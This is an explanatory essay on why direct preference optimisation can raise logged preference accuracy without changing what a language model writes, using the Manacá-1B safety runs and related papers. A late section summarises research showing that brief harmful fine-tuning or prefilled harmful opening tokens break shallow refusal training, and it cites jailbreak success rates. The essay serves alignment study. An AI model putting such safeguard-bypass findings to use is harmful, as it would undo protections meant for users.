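# Why DPO can change a model's preference scores without changing what it writes

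## What DPO trains, and three ways to measure its effect

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model on human comparisons and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning.

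During a DPO run, the software logs an "accuracy" figure, which can approach 100% while the model goes on answering much as it did before. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports a run in which the training reward metric reached 1.0 but the freely generated text did not change. This can happen because the logged figure depends on the probabilities of answers already in the dataset and doesn't measure what the model writes by itself.

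### How a model scores a given answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate an answer, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. To score an existing answer, the software feeds the answer to the model and reads the probability the model gave to the actual token at each position. This is called teacher forcing, and each prediction depends on the given text so far, not on the model's own output.

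Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so the usual practice is to add logarithms:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_i$ is its $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The model is $\pi$, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. The logarithms are natural, so log probabilities are in nats, and a gain of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72.

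These totals are large negative numbers even for ordinary text. If the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.55, the answer scores about −60 nats, or roughly one chance in 10²⁶. A perfectly good answer can score this low because any particular paragraph is very improbable, like any particular order of a shuffled deck. Longer answers also tend to score lower, because every extra token adds a negative term.

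### From a reward to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO code in the open-source library TRL, gives a toy example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Real answers are usually much longer. In the original recipe, the model to be trained writes both answers and people pick one, which makes the pairs on-policy. Rafailov and colleagues also allow reusing public datasets, whose pairs are off-policy if other models or people wrote the answers.

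DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The reason for this comparison lies in the derivation of the loss, which begins with the standard RLHF objective:

$$\text{maximise over } \pi: \quad R(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$R(\pi)$ is the average reward $r(x,y)$ of the answers $y$ that the model writes to the prompts $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those same answers. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ agree and grows as they become more different. The factor beta sets how strongly to penalize this difference.

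For any fixed reward this problem has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, reaches it by rearranging the objective into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and a reweighted version of the reference model, plus a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence has its minimum, zero, only where the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore the reweighted reference model itself:

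$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which makes the formula nearly useless as it stands. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

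The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice. It puts the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and since both answers share the same prompt, the $Z$ terms cancel. Replacing $\pi^{*}$ with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$, and looking for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, gives the DPO loss:

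$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_l) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

$\ell_\theta(y)$ is the log-probability of an answer under the model being trained, and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is its log-probability under the reference model. The formula gives the loss on one pair, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs in the dataset.

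The RLHF objective averages over text that the model writes, but the DPO loss uses only stored answers, so DPO training can run without the model generating any text.

Each of the two terms that begin with beta is an implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of an answer to the reference model's. The reward margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The loss on a pair depends only on this margin and falls as the margin rises.

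In the RLHF objective, a large beta keeps the model close to the reference and a small one lets it move further away, as Lambert explains in his lecture. In the DPO loss, beta multiplies log-probability changes, so a smaller beta requires a larger change to reach the same loss. Logged margins from runs with different betas are therefore not directly comparable. A margin of 1.0 means a relative change of 10 nats at a beta of 0.1, but only 2 nats at a beta of 0.5.

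The gradient of the loss pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The sigmoid factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to under 0.01 at a margin of 5, where the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.693.

Developers can use DPO without updating the whole model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the existing weights and trains a small low-rank matrix added to them. Hugging Face supports DPO with LoRA and suggests a learning rate of around 0.00001, which is higher than it suggests for full fine-tuning.

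### Reward accuracy, ranking accuracy and sampled behaviour

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin, regardless of the margin's size. TRL logs it as "rewards/accuracies". Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, written for a different toolkit, describes its "accuracy" metric similarly, as the implicit reward model's accuracy on the preference data. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero. If training then raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's by just 0.01 nats on every pair, reward accuracy would reach 100%.

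Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) argue that it matters more in practice than reward accuracy, because users sample from the trained model and not from its ratio to the reference. They also found it surprisingly low. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instruction-following comparisons, the openly available DPO model Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their theorem on perfectly optimised DPO would allow about 99% (the median over several values of beta).

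Length probably explains some of that shortfall. Chosen answers tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probabilities, and when Chen and colleagues normalised for length, the same model reached 54%. That is still poor, and the normalised figure has another problem, since it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. It is better used to check whether training corrected an ordering that the reference model had wrong. *SimPO* (2024) proposes a variant of DPO without a reference model, motivated by the same mismatch between DPO's reward and the likelihood that governs generation.

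Sampled behaviour is what the model writes when it generates freely. It is measured by how often the wanted behaviour appears, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. This takes a set of prompts, a sampling procedure and some way of judging the results. A common version is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline model's. Human judges are expensive and the choice of judges can skew the result, while language-model judges have their own biases. Sampled behaviour is therefore the noisiest and most expensive of the three measures, but it is the only one based on text the model generates. None of the metrics Hugging Face lists for DPO runs is computed from generated text.

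An invented pair shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training moves the two answers as follows.

| | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen answer (nats) | −60 | −52 | +8 |
| Rejected answer (nats) | −40 | −42 | −2 |
| Chosen minus rejected (nats) | −20 | −10 | +10 |
| Reward margin | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The chosen answer's implicit reward is 0.1 × 8 = +0.8 and the rejected answer's is 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, so the margin is +1.0. The loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.31, and the pair counts as a success in reward accuracy.

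Ranking accuracy counts this pair as a failure because the rejected answer is still 10 nats ahead, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. Before training, it was about 485 million times as probable. Closing the gap would take another 10 nats of relative change, and by then the margin would be 2.0 and the gradient weight on the pair would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an "undesirable solution space" of cases where the model has improved on the reference but still favours the rejected answer. In their account, DPO optimises an advantage relative to the reference model, so whether the chosen answer ends up ahead depends on how far behind it started.

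The table doesn't show what the model will write. After training, the chosen answer has a probability of about 3 in 10²³ and the rejected answer about 6 in 10¹⁹, so practically every sample will be some other text. Those other texts may have become more like the chosen answer, or they may not have changed in any way a reader would notice. Even if the chosen answer had become more likely than the rejected one, we wouldn't know which of these had happened. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the general point that the loss acts on the relative margin and does not directly constrain the absolute likelihoods or how probability spreads over other outputs.

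The theory of DPO gives a guarantee only for reward accuracy. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study contextual preference accuracy, which is reward accuracy over the whole population of possible pairs, with half credit for ties. They show that this accuracy falls short of the best attainable by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, which is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Guaranteeing an accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best therefore requires an excess loss of 0.005 or less. High accuracy is roughly what a well-optimised run should produce, and it is decent evidence that the optimisation worked. Wills and colleagues state that this accuracy alone does not establish better generations. The ratio between two answers can move in the preferred direction while both lose probability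 and the preferred answer remains the less likely of the two.

### What "internal preference" means, and which prompts to test on

In the table, the invented pair has a preference shift of +10 nats, which is the change in the relative log-probability of the given answers. This number is calculated entirely from the model's output probabilities under teacher forcing, and we can't infer anything from it about the model's beliefs or hidden representations. Saying that the model's "internal preference" changed and its behaviour did not is acceptable if "internal preference" means preference shift.

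Researchers have to measure hidden representations separately. *The Value Axis* (2026) does so in models trained with DPO to favour a particular word. Across 50 such models, the average rate of selecting the preferred word rose from 0.27 to 0.88, so the training clearly changed the models' choices in this narrow task. *The Value Axis* also examines a direction in the models' activations that it interprets as encoding whether the model is on the right track. In a sample of ten models, DPO raised the preferred word's rank along this direction when the word appeared in the model's own response but not when it appeared in the user's prompt, a difference that log-probabilities of stored answers could not have revealed.

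The result of each measure also depends on the prompts used. Held-out pairs from the same source as the training data are still in distribution. A test is out of distribution when its prompts, formats or tasks differ in kind from those in the training pairs. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports one such test, in which models trained on summaries of Reddit posts were tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same people labelled both sets, so the main difference is the prompts. The paper also reports a test that keeps the same source of prompts but uses new responses written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, left its out-of-distribution behaviour as an open question.

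The choice of prompts and the choice of measure are independent, and confusing them leads to wrong diagnoses. Suppose a model learns to summarise Reddit posts in the preferred style but still summarises news articles as before. The preference shift may not have extended to news articles, in which case reward accuracy on pairs of news summaries would be near chance. Or it may have extended to them, in which case reward accuracy would be high even though the generated summaries stayed the same. A standard log cannot distinguish these cases, because it reports reward accuracy on the pairs the developer supplied, and those usually come from the same source as the training data.

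## Why sampled text can stay the same when the scores move

When a language model responds to a harmful request, its first few tokens usually determine whether it will refuse. It nearly always refuses after opening with "Sorry" and helps after opening with "Sure". But DPO scores complete answers, so a gain on the thirtieth token adds as much to the margin as an equal gain on the first.

### How late tokens can supply the margin

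An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the reward margin is too:

$$\text{margin} = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{|y_w|} \Delta_i(y_w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{i=1}^{|y_l|} \Delta_i(y_l), \qquad \Delta_i(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

$\Delta_i(y)$ is how much training changed the log-probability of the answer's $i$-th token, in nats. Under teacher forcing, the term for token 30 of a refusal counts toward the score even if the model would almost never have written the 29 tokens before it, but in free generation the model reaches token 30 only by writing those 29 tokens itself.

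Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request only when its answer opens with "Sorry", which happens 0.1% of the time. The chosen answer in the training pair is a 40-token refusal with that opening. DPO raises the log-probability of each of the 40 tokens by 0.25 nats and leaves the rejected answer's probability unchanged. The refusal gains 10 nats in total, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as before. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 1.0, so the pair counts as a success.

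But the probability of "Sorry" has only risen from 0.1% to about 0.13%, since $e^{0.25}$ is about 1.28. The average number of refusals in 1,000 sampled answers has therefore gone from 1 to 1.3. A developer would need more than 200,000 samples from each model to detect that difference reliably (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power).

Nearly all of the 22,000-fold increase comes from tokens 2 to 40. Once the model has written "Sorry", this exact wording is about 17,000 times as likely to follow as it was before, at the expense of other refusals with the same opening. So most of the preference shift moved probability from some refusals to another refusal, which doesn't change how often the model refuses. The same model would behave very differently if the gain fell elsewhere:

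| Where the gain falls | Total gain | Reward margin (beta 0.1) | Probability of "Sorry" afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly on all 40 tokens | 10 nats | 1.0 | 0.13% |
| Only on tokens 2 to 40 | 10 nats | 1.0 | 0.10% |
| Only on the first token | 6.2 nats | 0.62 | 49% |

The last row has the smallest margin and the only change that a user would notice.

Gains on later tokens also weaken the gradient on the first token, because the gradient has the same weight for every token in the pair, and that weight falls as the margin grows. In the even case, the weight has nearly halved by the time the margin reaches 1.0, and 39 of the 40 tokens that contributed to the drop come after the first. If both answers start with the same token, that token gets no direct gradient at any margin, because its term appears in both sums and cancels.

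The assumption of an even spread is probably pessimistic, because an improbable opening token should gain more than the average token. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token and turns these into probabilities with the softmax function. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This derivative is 0.999 for "Sorry" at 0.1%, but only 0.4 for a later token at 60%. It is still unclear whether the opening token gains enough to change the sampled text when the gradients from dozens of later tokens also update the same weights.

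*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), which studies DPO and its relatives, supports the dilution explanation. It finds that early tokens have much lower log-probabilities than later ones, but that the later tokens are so numerous that they outweigh the early tokens' contribution to the implicit reward. It also points to exposure bias, in which early mistakes tend to grow because the model has to continue from its own text. The paper presents the mismatch between early tokens' importance in generation and their weight in the reward as one contributor to the gap between reward and generation.

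### Greedy decoding can hide larger shifts

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which selects the most probable token at every step. Two models with the same top choice at every step will write identical text, however much their other probabilities differ.

Suppose that before DPO the model opens with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 0.1% of the time, and that after DPO the figures are 42% and 30%. The log-probability of "Sorry" has risen by 5.7 nats, a huge change for one token. Ordinary sampling now produces refusals about three times in ten, but greedy decoding still picks "Sure" and may produce exactly the same answer as before.

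Sampling at a low temperature has a milder version of this effect. A temperature $T$ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. If the model had only two possible openings, a refusal at 30% and a compliance at 70%, it would refuse in 16% of samples at a temperature of 0.5 and in 1.4% at a temperature of 0.2.

Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small change. If the two openings are almost tied, a shift of a few hundredths of a nat can switch the greedy answer from compliance to refusal, which will look like a complete success on that prompt. Greedy output is therefore a fair test of a product that decodes greedily, but a poor way to find out whether training has changed the opening's probability at all.

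### The Manacá-1B runs

The opening example, in which the metric was perfect but the text did not change, comes from an October 2026 report by Menezes and colleagues at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. They trained Manacá-1B, a 1.72-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese, from scratch. After instruction tuning, it complied with nearly all harmful requests. The team tried to change this with DPO three times, twice on the first generation of the model and once on the second.

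Only the second attempt has a full table of training metrics. For that attempt, the team built on-policy pairs with a good refusal as the chosen answer and the harmful compliance they had observed as the rejected one. They ran two rounds of training with a beta of 0.1.

| | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| Epochs | 2 | 3 |
| Steps | 24 | 153 |
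| Chosen answer's implicit reward | about 0 | +0.85 |
| Reward margin | about 0.006 | 1.03 |
| Reward accuracy | 0.56 | about 1.0 |
| Refusals on held-out harmful prompts | no figure ("no effect") | 0 of 16 |

The first round simply had too little training. Its margin of 0.006 is a relative change of 0.06 nats at this beta, and its accuracy was close to chance.

The second round is harder to explain. Dividing the rewards by beta gives an average log-probability gain of about 8.5 nats for the chosen refusals. The margin was 10.3 nats, so the rejected harmful answers must have lost about 1.8. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the refusals became almost 5,000 times as probable and the harmful answers fell to about a sixth of their former probability. Yet the model refused none of the 16 held-out requests.

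The model apparently refused none of its four harmful training requests either. Menezes and colleagues write that it "complied 0/4 even on its own training prompts", where "complied" must mean that it did what the training wanted, which was to refuse. If "complied" meant answering the requests, the model would have refused all four, which would contradict the rest of the sentence. The first-generation model card, Hugging Face's *Manacá-1B-Instruct*, supports the first reading, since it records in Portuguese that on-policy DPO did not change generation, even on the training prompts.

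These numbers rule out two common explanations. The first is likelihood displacement, in which the margin grows while the chosen answer becomes less probable. Here the chosen answers became more probable, and that gain accounts for more than four-fifths of the margin. The second is a failure to generalise, which could explain the 16 held-out failures but not the four on prompts from the training set. Rounding during a merge can't be the cause either, because the team tested the adapter (the small set of weights that LoRA trains) without merging it into the model.

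Menezes and colleagues argue that the training metric compares two specific sequences, whereas the first token determines the model's behaviour in free generation. With a strong prior towards compliance and a small dataset, they say, DPO can train perfectly without changing what the model does. This fits the numbers well. If a typical refusal had 40 tokens and the 8.5 nats were spread evenly, the first token would have become about 24% more likely, an unnoticeable change if its probability started near zero. But the published rewards are totals for whole answers, and testing the explanation directly would require the first token's probability before and after training.

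A reward margin has no upper limit, so calling it "perfect" is also misleading. Accuracy does have a maximum of 1.0, but the two figures were similar only by coincidence. At a margin of 1.03, the gradient still has roughly half its initial weight. DPO had given nearly all the pairs a positive margin, but it could have gone much further. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have changed the text.

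The samples are also small. With 0 refusals in 16 trials, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, includes true refusal rates of up to 19%. With 0 in 4, it includes rates of up to 49%. If the refusal opening started at a probability of 0.1%, it would have to gain about 5 nats to reach 19%, so the samples could contain no refusals even if more than half of the run's 8.5 nats went to the first token. The example code on the Hugging Face model card uses greedy decoding, which would make such a shift even harder to see if the team also used it for the DPO tests. The result shows that reward accuracy can be almost perfect without any visible change in behaviour, but it comes from one small model and doesn't show how often this happens.

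The other two attempts are less informative. In the first, the team used off-policy pairs from the harmful subset of GigaVerbo, a Portuguese text collection, and reported that the model "over-optimized" and did not improve. In the third, on the second-generation model, they used third-party datasets, one with about 28,400 pairs, and again concluded that DPO was not what changed the model's safety. That result makes a small dataset a less convincing explanation, although the third-party pairs may have been unsuitable for other reasons.

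After supervised fine-tuning on refusals, both generations of the model refused most harmful requests. The team mixed the refusals with helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. In the first-generation model, which had refused nothing after DPO, refusals of held-out harmful requests rose from 0% to 75%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The second-generation run used rank-32 LoRA with 1,539 refusal examples, 280 helpful answers and 1,700 general examples. The resulting model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests, up from roughly 1–3%, and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

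This kind of training can change a model's behavior a lot. With an earlier mix, in which general data made up only 10.6% of the examples, the model refused all 16 harmful requests in the probe set and half of the 34 harmless ones. Raising the share of general data to about 48% and adding more examples of helping people in a crisis reduced wrongful refusals to 11.8% on the same small probes.

The difference between the two loss functions may explain the contrast. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the negative log-probability of each token in the refusal. An opening at 0.1% contributes 6.9 nats to that loss, about as much as eleven or twelve later tokens at 55%. The opening's gradient also doesn't shrink when the later tokens improve, because no shared margin connects them. But Menezes and colleagues weren't trying to compare the losses, and the amount of data and the content of the mix changed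 too, so we can't attribute the contrast entirely to the loss.

### Models that classify well and write badly

The same separation appeared earlier in a larger and better controlled comparison. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked why offline training gives worse results than online training. Offline training, the usual form of DPO, uses pairs of answers from a fixed dataset. In online training, the model writes new answers throughout, and a separate preference model picks the better one of each pair.

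Tang and colleagues trained models online and offline with the same loss, a close relative of DPO called IPO that pulls the log-ratio difference towards a fixed target. They used four collections of human comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. They relabelled all the data with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they used in place of human judges. The models they trained had 770 million parameters. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training gave better answers than offline training, and its peak performance was also higher.

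They then used the trained models as classifiers, with a measure that matches reward accuracy as defined above. The offline models classified 60–70% of the pairs in the dataset correctly. The online models wrote better answers but classified a little under 50% of the pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. Among the offline models alone, accuracy also had little correlation with the win rate, so choosing checkpoints by accuracy would have done almost nothing to improve the win rate.

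The online models have low accuracy because, as Tang and colleagues explain, their answers change as they learn, so they never train for long on any fixed set of pairs. Online training also bears on the first-token problem. Every answer in an online pair is one the model has just written, so training only covers contexts that sampling reaches. But relying on the model's own answers also limits online training, since a model that refuses once in 1,000 answers will almost never produce a refusal for the preference model to reward.

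The experiments did not support several simpler explanations. The researchers saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This hardly helped on three of the four collections, so a wider range of answers was not enough. Pairs written by a strong, fully trained online model also gave low win rates, which is evidence against answer quality as the cause. Larger models did not close the gap either. Generating the pairs with a model close to the starting model did help, but Manacá-1B's on-policy pairs were made in roughly that way, so this can't be sufficient by itself.

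The study is now old and did not test state-of-the-art models, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Unlike in the Manacá case, the winning answers in the dataset became less probable in all its experiments, most clearly in the offline ones. Accuracy can therefore fail to track generation whether the chosen answer gains or loses probability. Chen and colleagues found in the same year that ranking accuracy moves together with the win rate only while the model is close to its reference.

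### Safety training in the first few tokens

If the opening of a response decides the behaviour, effective safety training should change the opening most. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in two model families, Llama-2 and Gemma, after comparing safety-trained models with their base models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the safety-trained Gemma model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

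The researchers then gave the base and safety-trained versions of each model the same harmful answers under teacher forcing and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Conversely, when the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, had to start its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

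Qi and colleagues describe models whose behaviour changed almost completely while their predictions for most tokens of a harmful answer stayed nearly the same. The reverse happened in the Manacá run, where the scores of whole answers changed a good deal but the behaviour did not. Both results are possible because a few opening tokens strongly affect what the model writes but make up only a small part of the summed score.

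Qi and colleagues also measured how quickly training can undo a refusal. They used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful outputs rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most. Six steps changed this model's behaviour more than 153 steps of DPO changed Manacá-1B's. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuning used a different model and a learning rate 20 times as high, but it shows that a few steps can be enough when training changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens.

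Such shallow training is fragile. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer. They trace this to the training data. People rarely write examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning gets almost no penalty for what it would have written after a different opening. Adding examples that switch from a harmful answer to a refusal made the models more robust.

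*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks further into an answer by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and reading the model's hidden states there. A linear classifier can use these states to separate harmful from harmless content, and the separation gets clearer as the answer gets longer. The hidden states at the model's own generated tokens give a much weaker signal. So a model can have information that its answer is harmful and still continue writing it.

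In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) try to extend DPO's effect beyond the opening of a response. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose built-in refusals had been removed, using LoRA and a beta of 0.1. Their method sorts the pairs from easy to hard, according to whether the model's answer before this training is closer to the safe or the unsafe one. It then trains in three stages, replacing the reference model with the current model after each. Compared with standard DPO, the safe and unsafe answers ended up about 2.5 times as far apart in log-probability, and the change reached past the first few tokens. The success rate of five kinds of jailbreak attack, including one that forces the model to begin with a harmful opening, fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points.

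Changing the reference model may explain part of this. It resets every margin to zero and restores the gradient's full weight, so gains from an earlier stage no longer weaken the updates to tokens whose probabilities still need to change. Kumar and colleagues saw the difference between safe and unsafe answers jump at the start of each new stage.

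## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the chosen answer has grown relative to that of the rejected one since training began. Two models with the same relative growth have the same loss, even if one of them still gives a higher probability to the rejected answer or has moved most of its probability to answers that appear in no pair.

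### Why the rejected answer can stay ahead

Suppose the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ nats. Let $g$ be the chosen answer's lead in the model being trained. It starts at $-c$ and becomes positive once the chosen answer is ahead. The chosen answer's relative gain is $g + c$, so the loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g + c)\big), \qquad g = \ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l), \qquad c = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$$

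Here $\ell$ is again an answer's log-probability under the model named in the subscript.

The loss falls as $g$ rises, and the trained model ranks the pair correctly when $g$ is at least zero. Putting $g = 0$ into the formula therefore gives a threshold, which Chen and colleagues state as a theorem. The ranking is right if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The invented pair in the first section had log-probabilities of −60 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one, so $c$ was 20. At a beta of 0.1, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127 before the two answers are equally probable. The pair counts as correct under reward accuracy at any loss below 0.693. But a loss of 0.30, for example, corresponds to a relative gain of only 10.5 nats, which leaves the rejected answer 9.5 nats ahead, or about 13,000 times as probable.

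The threshold drops quickly as the rejected answer's initial lead grows, and so does the gradient that remains when the model gets there:

| Rejected answer's initial lead | Loss at which the ranking flips (beta 0.1) | Gradient weight at that point, relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 100% |
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 76% |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 24% |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 1.3% |
| 100 nats | 0.000045 | 0.009% |

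If the reference model ranks a pair correctly, the trained model does too whenever its loss on that pair is below 0.693. DPO can therefore preserve a correct ranking easily but may have great trouble fixing a wrong one.

A smaller beta raises the loss at which the chosen answer becomes as likely as the rejected one, but the chosen answer in the example still has to gain 20 nats on the rejected one. At a beta of 0.01, the two become equally likely at a loss of 0.598, with 90% of the initial gradient weight left. At a beta of 0.5, this happens at a loss of 0.000045, when the gradient has practically vanished.

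Leads of several hundred nats occur in practice. Chen and colleagues give examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between chatbot answers. In one, the user says they will check a VPN provider on a review site. The chosen answer is a long paragraph about comparing VPNs, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The reference model, Pythia-2.8B, favoured the short answer by 457.6 nats. At a beta of 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ to flip this ranking. The measured loss, averaged over three training runs, was 3.05. This is above the starting value, so the short answer's lead had grown in at least one run.

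This ranking depends mostly on length. Any sensible model would assign a particular long paragraph a lower probability than "You're welcome", and we wouldn't want DPO to change that. The theorem describes a real limit on what we can infer from the loss, but the model doesn't necessarily behave badly on a pair that falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

Even perfect training can leave the rejected answer ahead. If a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefer the chosen answer, and their preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy under either RLHF or DPO satisfies

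$$g^{*} = -c + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where $g^{*}$ is the chosen answer's lead under that policy.

When three in four raters prefer the chosen answer and beta is 0.1, the last term is 10 × log 3, or about 11 nats, which is too small to overturn a 20-nat lead for the rejected answer under the reference model. At least 88% of raters would have to prefer the chosen answer to overturn that lead, because the KL penalty keeps the model near the reference unless the preference is strong enough to outweigh it.

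Most datasets, however, record only one label per pair, so every preference looks unanimous. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and a wrong ranking would eventually flip if training could continue long enough. With IPO, the DPO relative that Tang and colleagues used, it might never flip. Chen and colleagues show that if the rejected answer's initial lead exceeds IPO's fixed target for the relative gain, a model with zero loss always ranks the pair wrongly.

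### How often DPO corrects a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of openly available models on six preference datasets. Most of the models tuned with DPO or RLHF scored below 60% on the common datasets, and accuracy was nearly the same before and after DPO. On the HH-RLHF test set, Zephyr-7B went from 46.2% to 46.5% and Tulu-2-7B from 46.7% to 46.1%. On UltraFeedback, the model had to put four answers in exactly the right order, which random guessing would achieve about 4% of the time. Zephyr got the order right 1.5% of the time before DPO and 1.8% after.

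The one clear exception was a synthetic dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, on which Zephyr reached 79.6% after DPO, or 95.1% when corrected for length. But it had scored 78.9% and 94.3% before DPO, so the reference model accounts for nearly all of both results.

These scores are also far below the ideal accuracy given by the formula for perfect training. On AlpacaFarm's validation data, where several people labelled each pair, the gap in four tuned models ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points. It was smallest for Gemma-7B-IT, with a length-normalised accuracy of 54% against an ideal of 73%, and largest for Llama-2-7B-Chat, at 40% against 99% without normalisation.

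I would not read these gaps as only a measure of how badly DPO optimises its own loss. The ideal depends on beta, which is unknown for some of the models, so Chen and colleagues took the median over five values of beta from 0.01 to 10. Many of the models also have undocumented training data and may never have been trained on pairs like these.

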